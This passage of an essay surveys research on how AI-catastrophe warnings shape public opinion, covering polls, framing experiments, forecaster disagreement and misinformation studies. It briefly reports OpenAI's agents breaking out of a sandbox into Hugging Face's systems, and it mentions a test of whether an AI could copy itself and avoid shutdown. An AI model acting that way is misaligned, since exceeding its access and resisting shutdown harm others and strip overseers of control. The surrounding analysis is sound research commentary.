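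A reader of the research suggested that people look at whether others like them are worried, and that too many of the people giving warnings are "nerdy white men". David Moss, who wrote the research, replied that women in the group's surveys expected more harm from AI than men did and were more supportive of a pause. He would have expected the opposite if listeners mainly followed people who resembled them. Women could still be more worried for reasons unrelated to the speakers, so an experiment that varied the messenger would be a better test.

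### Three executives and a break-in

Engagious, a consultancy that tests political messages, did research that was closer to the warnings of 2026. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups it ran in July and August with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message.

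In the first round, the script gave warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Political loyalty alone does not explain the difference, since Musk had spent heavily to help elect Donald Trump in 2024. In the second round, the consultancy replaced the executives with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change made the script much more persuasive and that the warning no longer seemed like scaremongering.

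The two rounds were not a controlled experiment. The groups were small, and nobody assigned people at random to hear one script or the other. The consultancy had also made other changes to the script, for example dropping a claim that AI makes people dumber and acknowledging that the danger sounded like science fiction. The opposing script, which promised great benefits from AI, was weak by the consultancy's own account, so participants never had to weigh the warning against a good reply. The consultancy wanted to find a message that worked, and it judged success by how far people accepted the message.

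The results suggest that a warning can persuade people who don't trust the person giving it. Ruth can compare several accounts of a break-in, whereas she has to take an executive's private fears on trust. But participants were responding to one vivid story about a model that escaped its "sandbox", the isolated system in which engineers test it. The story reminded several of them of films such as *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Melanie Mitchell describes the same events as a company's security failure, and her account might have led participants to a different conclusion. Getting from a break-in to human extinction takes several more steps, and Engagious does not report asking participants what those steps would be.

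In the first round, participants supported all six of the consultancy's proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Someone may want the government to test AI systems because she worries about children or jobs. A campaign that takes her support as proof that she accepted its warning will overestimate how far she followed the speaker or the argument.

### When someone contradicts the warning

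Outside focus groups, people usually hear from opponents too. In 2007, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested rival ways of framing debates about urban growth and about whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally. A plan to limit building, for example, can be framed as protecting open land or as making housing expensive. A frame's effect depended more on how strong people found it than on how often they heard it. Hearing both sides weakened the influence of frames without removing it, and strong frames on opposite sides tended to cancel each other out.

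ControlAI's plan to keep repeating its messages may therefore achieve less than stronger messages would. But in this research, a strong frame is one that people find compelling, and it may appeal to their values while resting on poor evidence.

The timing of messages also affects how much weight people give them. In 2010, Chong and Druckman reported that when days or weeks separated two opposing messages, most people gave more weight to the later one because the effect of the first had faded. Suppose a warning raises Ruth's concern by 20 points, a reassurance lowers it by 20, and half of any effect disappears each week. If she hears both on the same day, her concern does not change. If she hears the reassurance two weeks after the warning, only 5 of the first 20 points remain, and she ends up 15 points less concerned than she started. If she hears the same two messages in the opposite order,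 again two weeks apart, she ends up 15 points more concerned.

People who thought harder about the first message had more stable opinions and gave more weight to what they had heard first. This fits Chaiken's finding that opinions last longer when they rest on arguments. But these people may not have considered the later message fairly, whereas those who thought less about the first message forgot it.

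Druckman and Toby Bolsen published experiments in 2011 on opinions about genetically modified food and carbon nanotubes, tiny tubes of carbon with possible uses in energy technology. Adding factual evidence to an argument made it little more persuasive than the same kind of argument without evidence. Once people had formed an opinion, they also interpreted new facts in its favour. Ruth's first impression of AI may similarly decide whether she sees the Hugging Face incident as proof of the danger or as a mistake that engineers can correct. The focus groups responded more strongly to a factual account, but most participants were hearing of the incident for the first time, and a dramatic story is different from a technical finding.

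*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026) reports an experiment on AI and jobs by Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Only 24% picked the correct one of three descriptions of how chatbots work, fewer than the third expected from guessing. Some participants then read an invented political statement that was either one-sided or balanced.

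| Statement about AI and automation | Change in the share who wanted politicians to intervene (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 |
| Balanced | +4.0 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 |

If people had given the two sides equal weight, the balanced statement would have raised the share by about 2 points. Its effect was larger, which is consistent with other evidence that people give more weight to the alarming side, although the statement also promised its own mixture of policies.

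Battiston and colleagues also found that hopeful people responded more to the pessimistic statement and gloomy people more to the optimistic one, so the statements tended to bring the two groups closer. Each group may have learnt something from the side it had neglected, or people who were already very gloomy may have had little room to become gloomier. Nobody in the experiment knew which party the statement came from.

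In September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Calling them a hoax gives no information about how AI works, so anyone who judged the messages by their content should have found a detailed warning stronger. But audiences also knew that the word came from the president, whom millions of people already trusted or distrusted.

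Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus tested the effect of such political signals in a 2013 study of oil drilling and immigration. When participants learnt that the parties were sharply divided, they tended to adopt their own party's position whether its arguments were strong or weak, and they were more confident in the opinions they reached this way. In this debate, both the reduced sensitivity to argument quality and the increased confidence count as signs of lost judgement. If AI becomes a party issue, some people will dismiss the danger because Trump does, and others will believe in it because he dismisses it, whatever the arguments.

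Warning people about politicisation in advance can help them resist it. In *Counteracting the Politicization of Science*, Bolsen and Druckman (2015) tested such warnings in experiments on fracking and carbon nanotubes with representative samples of Americans. Telling people that politics might distort the science weakened the effect of later attempts to politicise it and made information about scientific agreement more persuasive. This helps when experts agree. On AI, a warning that critics are politically motivated could also teach people to ignore Ball or Mitchell, whose objections deserve an answer.

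### What the polls of 2026 can show

Journalists soon linked public concern to the warnings. In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) interpreted a Politico poll as showing that most Americans believed AI leaders' claims that the technology could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of people saw at least a moderate risk "in the wake of warnings from industry figures".

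In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. At least 47% must therefore have held both views, since the two percentages add up to 147%.

Those people did not simply defer to Amodei or Altman. They may have believed Hinton or Coxon instead, or reacted to the summer's incident. A warning can also persuade people who distrust the speaker, if they think he would admit a danger in his own product only when it was real. Distrust may itself cause their concern, since a dangerous technology is more worrying when people they don't trust control it.

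The public did not adopt the warnings' emphasis on AI acting on its own either. In a Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Most respondents to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) did worry that AI would act on its own to harm people, but they wanted to slow its development rather than stop it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

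High levels of concern do not mean that most people expect a catastrophe. In a comment on the Rethink Priorities research, Moss pointed out that "How worried are you?" measures a feeling, whereas a question about probability measures a belief. A person can be very concerned about a 5% chance of extinction. The 73% level of concern in September's Quinnipiac poll is therefore compatible with the 27% who told Jain's pollsters in early summer that extinction was likely, and the difference between the two figures does not measure the warnings' effect.

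Trends should be more informative, but they do not all show a surge in September. Pollsters have repeatedly asked whether AI is developing too fast. The table compares Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) with a May YouGov poll (2026) and an October AP-NORC Center poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

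| Poll in 2026 | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | 63% | | |
| YouGov, May | 71% | 77% | 68% |
| AP-NORC, October | 64% | About 75% | About 50% |

The overall figure was almost the same in October as in February, despite the biggest wave of warnings so far. The gap between the parties, however, was about 9 points in May and about 25 in October. This is consistent with Republicans following Trump, but the polls came from different organisations, and small differences in method or wording can shift the answers. Pew, for instance, let people say that they were not sure.

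YouGov's figures also show a growing political divide. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45% to 44%. In late September 2026, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* found that 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. The first comparison covers only two dates, so it doesn't show whether the divide opened before or after Trump spoke.

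Much of the change in public opinion also came before September. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them, poll finds* (2026) reported in March that 55% of Americans in a Quinnipiac poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in about a year. When Quinnipiac asked again in September, the figure was 53%. An earlier YouGov poll had found that concern about AI ending the human race grew after March 2025. Americans were also worried about jobs. Gallup (2026) found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 73% in 2025. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his work to self-driving trucks, but he also mentioned *Terminator*. A pollster who records only that someone like him is concerned cannot tell how much of that concern comes from trucks, films or warnings.

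Events and warnings are especially hard to separate because the warnings were partly about the events. Amodei cited the attack by OpenAI's agents as a reason to slow down, so his readers read about the incident and the warning together. Suppose concern had risen by 8 points among people who had heard of Coxon and by 2 points among everyone else. The 6-point difference would not be a reliable measure of his influence, because people who had heard of him probably followed the news more closely and so would also have heard more about the attack, layoffs and data centres. Some may have paid attention to him because they were already becoming worried.

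Researchers could separate these influences by randomly assigning people to see Coxon's warning, an account of the attack, both or neither, then comparing the groups. Engagious had the materials for a similar experiment, but it tested its two scripts on different people in different weeks, while news of the attack was spreading.

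## Whether fear helps people judge distant risks

Suppose Ruth smells gas in the school kitchen. She is frightened, so she clears the building and calls an engineer, who finds either a leak or a harmless cause, such as old cabbage. Within an hour she knows whether her fear was justified, and she will judge slightly better next time.

People have little or no chance to check their fear of a distant risk against the outcome, because the outcome is too far ahead. Coxon's warning has the same problem even though his deadline, the end of the decade, is only a few years away, because the only conclusive proof would come too late for anyone to learn from it.

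### What usually corrects a fear

Suppose Ruth thinks two views equally likely: that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years, or that it has no chance at all. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, her confidence in the first view should fall only from 50% to about 47%, because even under that view humanity had a 90% chance of surviving the decade. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a related difficulty: the questions that matter most may take decades to answer, while those that can be answered soon may have little to do with the danger.

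People also lose fears through experience. Someone who is afraid of dogs may calm down after meeting several friendly ones, and each meeting is evidence about dogs. Ruth can use a chatbot every day without coming to harm, but that is weak evidence about a system far more capable than any human. Her daily use could calm her, and a film about killer machines could frighten her, but she would learn little about such a system from either.

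A nervous flyer can look up a base rate, the share of similar past cases that ended badly. With AI, people disagree about which cases are similar. No earlier invention has killed everyone, which suggests a very low rate, but the spread of humans drove many less intelligent animals to extinction, which suggests a high one. Ruth's fear may affect which comparison seems natural to her, and she has no neutral rate to check that comparison against.

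Ruth could deal with the gas herself, but reducing the danger from AI would take laws and international agreements. She might sign a petition and never learn whether it helped, which could lead her, as in Witte's model, to control her fear instead of the danger. She also has less to lose from misjudging AI, because her one vote will hardly change policy, whereas misjudging the gas could kill her.

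Experience corrects unfounded calm no better than unfounded fear. Someone who dismisses the danger will also see years pass without a catastrophe, and may take this as stronger evidence for their view than it is.

### Why extinction may be hard to think about

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that messages about extinction face three psychological obstacles, one of which is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of mortality make people defend their self-esteem and their worldview. People may therefore notice a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* but quickly dismiss it.

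Most people also underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity keeps multiplying by the same factor. If an AI ability doubles every six months, it will be 1,024 times as great after five years. Someone who sees the first doubling and expects the same amount to be added every six months will predict that it will be only 11 times as great. Trippenbach and colleagues think this bias makes fast scenarios such as "AI 2027" feel unrealistic. Correcting it would show Ruth how much the ability would grow if the doubling continued, but she would still have to judge whether it will continue.

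The remaining obstacle is that people engage more easily with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues contrast this with nuclear war, the subject of the 1983 film *The Day After*. Its audience had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many people at the time remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

Avoidance would stop people from assessing a warning at all, while a poor sense of exponential growth could make those who do assess it underrate the danger. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred these obstacles from research on other subjects and had no direct experimental evidence that the same obstacles apply to AI.

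An October 2025 survey tested which messages might move people to act. In it, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the messages, and chose the most and least compelling with actions such as signing a petition in mind. A message chosen equally often as most and least compelling scored about zero.

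Jobs and children ranked highest, and existential risk ranked lowest. It came last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24.

Because this method forces people to choose, it shows only how the messages rank against one another. Ruth might be willing to sign a petition on any of the six subjects, but if she cared most about her pupils, the extinction messages would still score badly with her. The test also measured mobilisation rather than accuracy, so a false claim about jobs could outscore a true one about extinction. Someone who thinks extinction unlikely, or doubts that a petition would prevent it, has a good reason to prefer another message.

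Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with extinction messages. The response to Coxon's post makes that look doubtful, although viewing a post is not the same as mobilising.

### Fear of a warming planet

Climate change is the best-studied danger that shares some of these features, and researchers have long disagreed about whether frightening people about it engages or numbs them. *The Role of Emotion in Global Warming Policy Support and Opposition* cites Finucane's argument that negative emotions lead people to process information more deeply, and a light-bulb experiment by Meijnders and colleagues in which moderate fear seemed to help but intense fear did not. Others have warned that gloomy messages demoralise people into doing nothing.

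Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) found some support for both sides in an experiment with 59,440 people in 63 countries, reported in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*. Participants either completed one of 11 short exercises or read a literary passage. One exercise used "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change. Afterwards, participants could have real trees planted by completing up to eight pages of a dull task, which was to tick numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit.

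The gloomy messages raised willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other exercise. But people who had seen them planted fewer trees than those who had read the literary passage. They may have despaired, or they may have run out of time or patience, since the exercises that reduced tree planting were also the longest. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each exercise took, five exercises increased tree planting, but the gloomy messages did not.

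Gloom also reduced support for climate policies among people who doubted climate change or were unsure about it. The average participant already believed firmly in climate change, scoring about 86 out of 100. An AI warning would reach many more people who are unsure, so a similar reaction could matter more.

Making climate change feel closer in time and place strengthened belief more than any other exercise, which gives some support to the idea of a personal anchor. However, the gain was only 2.3 points out of 100, and the exercise also seemed to reduce tree planting. In a linked study, behavioural scientists could not accurately predict the American results for tree planting, which is a reason for caution about predicting the effects of AI warnings from psychological theory alone.

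*Fear motivates and dread stalls* (Gradidge, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at 418 British participants from the same project. People who reported more fear supported climate policies more, while those who reported more dread supported them less. Neither emotion predicted belief in climate change or the number of trees people planted. Gradidge and colleagues suggest that dread may be an intense form of fear that reduces motivation.

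This is weak evidence about frightening messages. People reported how they felt at that moment, not how they felt about the climate, and they did so at the end of the survey. Their answers and gender together accounted for only about 5% of the differences in policy support. Gradidge and colleagues also tested ten emotions against three outcomes, and 30 tests would typically produce one or two apparently significant results by chance.

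With the other emotions held equal, policy support was 0.20 standard deviations higher for each additional standard deviation of fear, and 0.24 lower for each additional standard deviation of dread. Even if both relationships are real and causal, a message that raised fear and dread equally would hardly change support.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet, so researchers can treat stronger belief as an improvement, but experts disagree widely about AI catastrophe, so a higher estimate of its likelihood might be a mistake. Thermometers record warming year by year, many people have experienced floods or heatwaves, and anyone can plant a tree. Ruth has no similar record of progress towards an AI catastrophe, and no obvious action to take like planting a tree. Opinions about AI also seem less settled, so a warning may change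 them more easily, and people may have less opportunity to find out whether the change was right.

### Two months of careful disagreement

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, offers a benchmark for the effects of fear because it looks at how people judge AI risk when nobody is trying to frighten them. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, brought together 11 sceptics about AI catastrophe and 11 people concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

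Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read, debated online and held one-to-one video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. They also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk by 2100. Most of these questions would have answers by 2030.

The table gives each group's median answers. "Existential catastrophe" meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. "Powerful AI" meant AI that outperforms people at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

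| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI kills more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
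| Chance of extinction or another severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Even the small convergence had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because of how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI. Excluding one who had corrected a typing error, five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

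Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the species that died out after humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments, whereas the sceptics wanted real demonstrations of danger.

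*Why They Disagree* (2025), which analysed arguments about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, also found that AI's supporters and critics disagree mainly about causes and forecasts, and less about morals. Ruth therefore cannot settle the question by consulting her values or noticing how strongly she feels.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points. Both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds, so even skilled forecasters planned to rely partly on other people's judgement.

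These results suggest that people can disagree widely about AI even when nobody has panicked or failed to listen. They also suggest that sudden certainty is premature. The newcomers at Soares's Harvard talk raised their estimates and grew more confident within about an hour. They may have been right to raise their estimates, but people who knew both sides far better were still about 20 points apart after two months.

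The benchmark is imperfect because Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants who strongly disagreed and who may be unusually hard to persuade. The researchers also did not report measuring fear, and some of the concerned participants may have been frightened for years.

Some decisions may not require an accurate estimate of the risk. One participant thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. If that is right, a frightened listener who reacts the same way to both probabilities may still support a sensible policy, even though her reaction looks like what Sunstein calls probability neglect.

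### What later events have settled

Most of the cruxes will not have answers until 2030. But the sceptics came from a larger tournament in 2022, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the predictions of 169 superforecasters and experts.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, compared with the experts' 24.6%. Trouble predicting exponential growth might explain this, though both groups overestimated progress in green technology.

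The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Good forecasters did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of existential risk than poor ones. Goldman's advice to check an expert's record is therefore of little help to Ruth here so far.

The sceptics in the 2023 project said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views. OpenAI's agents have since attacked another company's systems, so asking the same 11 people again would usefully test whether evidence can change their minds.

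### Attention, action and accuracy

Fear most clearly helps by drawing attention to a risk, but the attention may not last. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" peaked around the 2023 statement but remained rare, while news of suicides linked to chatbots drew far more searches. Their data ended in September 2025, so they cannot show whether interest lasted longer after Coxon's post.

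Whether fear leads people to act seems to depend on how much effort the action takes. The gloomy climate messages made people more willing to share a fact online but no more willing to do tedious work for the cause. AI campaigns mostly ask for small things, such as a signature or an email, so fear may help them even if it would not sustain years of political effort.

Almost no research has tested whether fear makes people's judgements of distant risks more accurate. Some worried people forecast AI progress well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines the predictions of 421 people, three-quarters of whom saw more than a 10% chance that highly advanced AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

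| What they predicted for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on a very hard mathematics test | 40% | 40.7% |
| Best AI score on a cybersecurity test | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters Epoch AI studied made some very good forecasts despite their worry, and not all of their errors exaggerated AI's progress. But Epoch AI did not compare the more worried forecasters with the less worried ones. Most of them also had some experience in AI, so their knowledge may explain their success better than their worry does.

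A direct test would give one group of forecasters a frightening account of AI and another group a calm account of the same facts, then compare their predictions about the following year. If one group predicted better, that would still be weak evidence that it judged the risk of extinction better, because forecasters' accuracy in the 2022 tournament did not correlate with their beliefs about long-term risk.

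For questions that nobody can answer yet, Karger and colleagues propose that teams of accurate forecasters predict the median of one another's estimates. Each team could then learn its score within days instead of decades. The researchers regard this as an imperfect substitute for checking predictions against events. A frightened team might become very good at predicting other forecasters' views on extinction without getting better at judging how likely it is.

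## Whether the way a warning is given decides its effect

Nobody can yet tell whether a judgement about AI catastrophe is right, but researchers can check whether people judge videos and news stories correctly. Many have studied warnings about misinformation and about deepfakes, which are realistic computer-made videos of people saying things they never said. Such studies can test whether a warning makes people better at telling true from false or simply makes them doubt everything.

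### Suspicion and discernment

The psychologist Bertram Gawronski separates these two changes with signal detection theory, a method once used for analysing radar. A radar operator who reports an aircraft at every flicker will rarely miss one but will raise many false alarms, while an operator who reports almost nothing will do the opposite. The two may still be equally good at telling an aircraft from noise.

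With news, discrimination is how well a person tells true items from false ones, and bias is a general readiness to answer "true" or "false" whatever the item. A common measure of discrimination is

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *H* is the share of true items that a person accepts and *F* is the share of false items that she accepts. The function *z* turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Someone who accepts true and false items equally often has a *d′* of zero. The table shows two ways in which a warning might change how Ruth reads headlines.

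| Ruth | True headlines accepted (*H*) | False headlines accepted (*F*) | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a warning | 80% | 40% | 1.09 |
| More suspicious | 65% | 25% | 1.06 |
| More discerning | 80% | 25% | 1.52 |

A researcher who showed Ruth only false headlines would see the same improvement whether she had become better at telling true headlines from false ones or only more suspicious. But if she has only become more suspicious, she also rejects more true headlines, and her *d′*, which measures how well she tells the two apart, hardly changes. She still makes 30 mistakes in every 100 headlines when half are false, but when only one in ten is false, her mistakes rise from 22 to 34 in every 100.

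Suspicion may be a more common problem than gullibility. *Gullibility's Mirror Image*, from the John Templeton Foundation, reports that Gawronski and his colleagues concluded that people are quite good at telling true information from false, and that bias more often makes them doubt truths than believe falsehoods.

### A warning about fake videos

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested a general warning like those in news reports. They filmed an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine, and they made a deepfake of the same speech. About 1,400 Americans watched one of the two videos. Half of them saw text above the video warning that computers could now convincingly make people appear to say things they had never said.

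On a seven-point scale, the warning raised people's belief that the video was fake by 0.50 points among those watching the deepfake and by 0.73 points among those watching the real speech. The difference between these increases could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign that the warning helped people tell the videos apart.

In a second experiment, 1,925 people who knew that Mitt Romney was a Republican watched a real clip from 2002 in which he promised to protect a woman's right to choose. The warning raised the share who thought the clip was fake from 24% to 35%. It also made people 14 percentage points less likely to say, correctly, that Romney had once supported access to abortion.

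Some extra doubt was reasonable, because anyone who learns that computers can fake a speech has reason to be less sure that a surprising one is real. But the warning didn't explain how to recognise a fake, so viewers had no way to tell which videos to doubt. Ternovski and colleagues caution that other ways of informing people might work better. They showed the warning directly above the video and did not test how long its effect lasted.

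A researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun reported that written information and interactive games both improved people's ability to spot political deepfakes. This would mean people had become better at telling fake videos from real ones only if they still accepted the real ones.

General suspicion can also protect people who have something to hide. In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) found that politicians could gain support by falsely claiming that real scandals were fake, a benefit they call the "liar's dividend". If constant warnings led the public to doubt everything it heard about AI, a company could similarly dismiss a true report of a dangerous accident as hype.

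### Fact-checks and training

Specific help does not always avoid this problem. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) showed people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong two mock Facebook posts, then asked them to rate the accuracy of true and false claims. The posts contained fact-checks, tips for spotting fake or biased news, or news coverage of misinformation. Each kind had two versions, one similar to current practice and one that the researchers hoped would cause less suspicion. A control group saw none of the posts.

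In the United States, five of the six versions reduced belief in false claims, but four of the six also increased doubt about true ones. The researchers' attempts to reduce suspicion made little difference. For example, one version of the news coverage added that misinformation is not widespread, but it increased doubt about true claims as much as the version without that statement. More than a third of participants failed a check of whether they had noticed such differences, so a clearer version might have worked better. The pattern was similar in Poland, while in Hong Kong none of the effects was statistically significant. A week later, all the US effects had disappeared.

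Only the fact-checks increased the gap between Americans' ratings of true and false claims. Hoes and colleagues treat this as better discernment, but Philip Higham, a psychologist at the University of Southampton, and his co-authors warn that such gaps can be misleading. A trusting reader might accept 95% of true claims and 70% of false ones. If she became more suspicious and accepted 71% and 29%, the gap would grow from 25 to 42 percentage points, but her *d′*, a measure of how well she distinguishes true claims from false ones, would stay at about 1.1. Some of the fact-checks' apparent benefit could therefore also come from increased suspicion.

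Inoculation, or "prebunking", is training meant to help people recognise manipulation techniques. A short video or game shows them a weak example of a misleading technique and explains how it works. Two recent reviews differ on whether this helps.

| Review | Data | Effect on discrimination | Effect on bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* | 33 experiments, 37,025 people | Improved | No increase in suspicion |
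| *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* | 30 experiments, 30,530 people | No improvement from inoculation or media literacy training | People more likely to call items false |

The reviews used different collections of experiments and different statistical methods, and either difference might explain why they disagree. Sander van der Linden, one of the main researchers on inoculation, co-wrote the favourable review, which is a reason to want independent confirmation but not to reject the result.

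The unfavourable review also found that paying people for correct answers made them better at telling true news from false, without changing their bias. This suggests that many people can tell the difference when they make an effort, which fits Chaiken's finding that students focused more on arguments when they expected to discuss the topic again. Although nobody can pay Ruth for a correct answer about human extinction, a forecasting contest could reward her for predicting next year's AI developments.

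Training can reach many people cheaply. In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (2026), van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues showed young British Instagram users a 19-second video about emotional manipulation. Its example was an invented headline that linked yoga to "terrifying full body cancer". In a later quiz, 60% of people who had watched at least half of the video recognised the manipulation in another headline, compared with 38% of a control group. Five months later, the figures were 66% and 44%.

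However, Instagram allowed only one test question, which used a manipulative headline, so people who had begun to see manipulation everywhere would have scored as well as people who had learnt to recognise it. Only about 1% of the users the researchers approached answered the question, and those who chose to watch the video may have been more interested in the subject than the control group.

The lesson of that video would be hard to apply to AI. The researchers acknowledge that a message can be emotional without being misleading. A viewer who has learnt to recognise fearmongering might notice that comparing AI to "Terminator" is not evidence, or she might dismiss Coxon because he sounds frightened. To find out which, researchers would have to show her sound and unsound warnings that were equally alarming.

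### Admitting uncertainty

Experts may worry that people will stop trusting them if they admit how little they know. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read about figures such as the unemployment rate. Some saw only a single number, while others also saw a range or a statement that the true figure could be higher or lower.

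People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, mainly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. This suggests that experts can be open about doubt without losing much trust, and that a numerical range is less likely to reduce trust than a vague phrase such as "there is some uncertainty".

Noticing that a number is uncertain is a small part of good judgement, because it can stop people from being overconfident. But the experiments mainly measured trust and how uncertain people thought the numbers were. They did not test whether people who saw a range made better decisions or could tell a good estimate from a poor one.

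Hubinger's figure of more than 10% for extinction risk is a personal judgement, whereas statisticians can calculate a margin of error for unemployment from the size of their survey. If he gave a range of 5% to 30%, Ruth might think he had calculated it in a similar way. She would learn more if he also explained what the range was based on and why other researchers gave much lower figures.

### Explaining how the danger arises

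If Ruth knew why an AI system might become dangerous, she might judge a new claim about it better. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested a similar idea with warnings about using chatbots for health advice. They registered their predictions in advance and recruited 500 American adults.

One group saw only the usual notice that AI can make mistakes. The other four read a series of cards about particular risks, each with an example of a bad answer and an explanation of what was wrong with it. Two of these groups also read about what causes the risks, for example that a chatbot generates text according to probabilities and often cannot trace its sources. Everyone then looked at the same five conversations about health, on subjects such as diabetes and loneliness.

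| Comparison | Trust in AI for health information | Confidence in deciding when to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk cards instead of the usual notice | Fell from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5 | No significant change (3.97 and 3.85 out of 5) |
| Health risks instead of general risks | Fell further | No significant change |
| Mechanisms as well as risks | No significant change | No significant change |

Zhou and colleagues expected the explanations to lower trust and raise confidence. Trust was slightly lower among people who read them, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Explanations may need to be more practical. The researchers took theirs from classifications written for specialists and kept much of the original language. Many participants concluded that they should verify important information, but they rarely said what they would check or how.

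The cards helped some people notice problems. One participant had thought some of the chatbot's answers were fine before reading on the cards what was wrong with them. But another misunderstood an example about privacy and concluded that AI could retrieve a real person's medical records. A vivid example can therefore teach people about a risk or mislead them about it.

Among people who saw only the usual notice, those who knew the least about how chatbots work trusted them the most and were the most confident about when to use them. The risk cards lowered the trust and confidence of less-informed people, bringing both closer to the levels of better-informed people. This would have been an improvement if the less-informed people had been overconfident. People who knew more about AI became more confident after reading the cards, perhaps because they could use the information.

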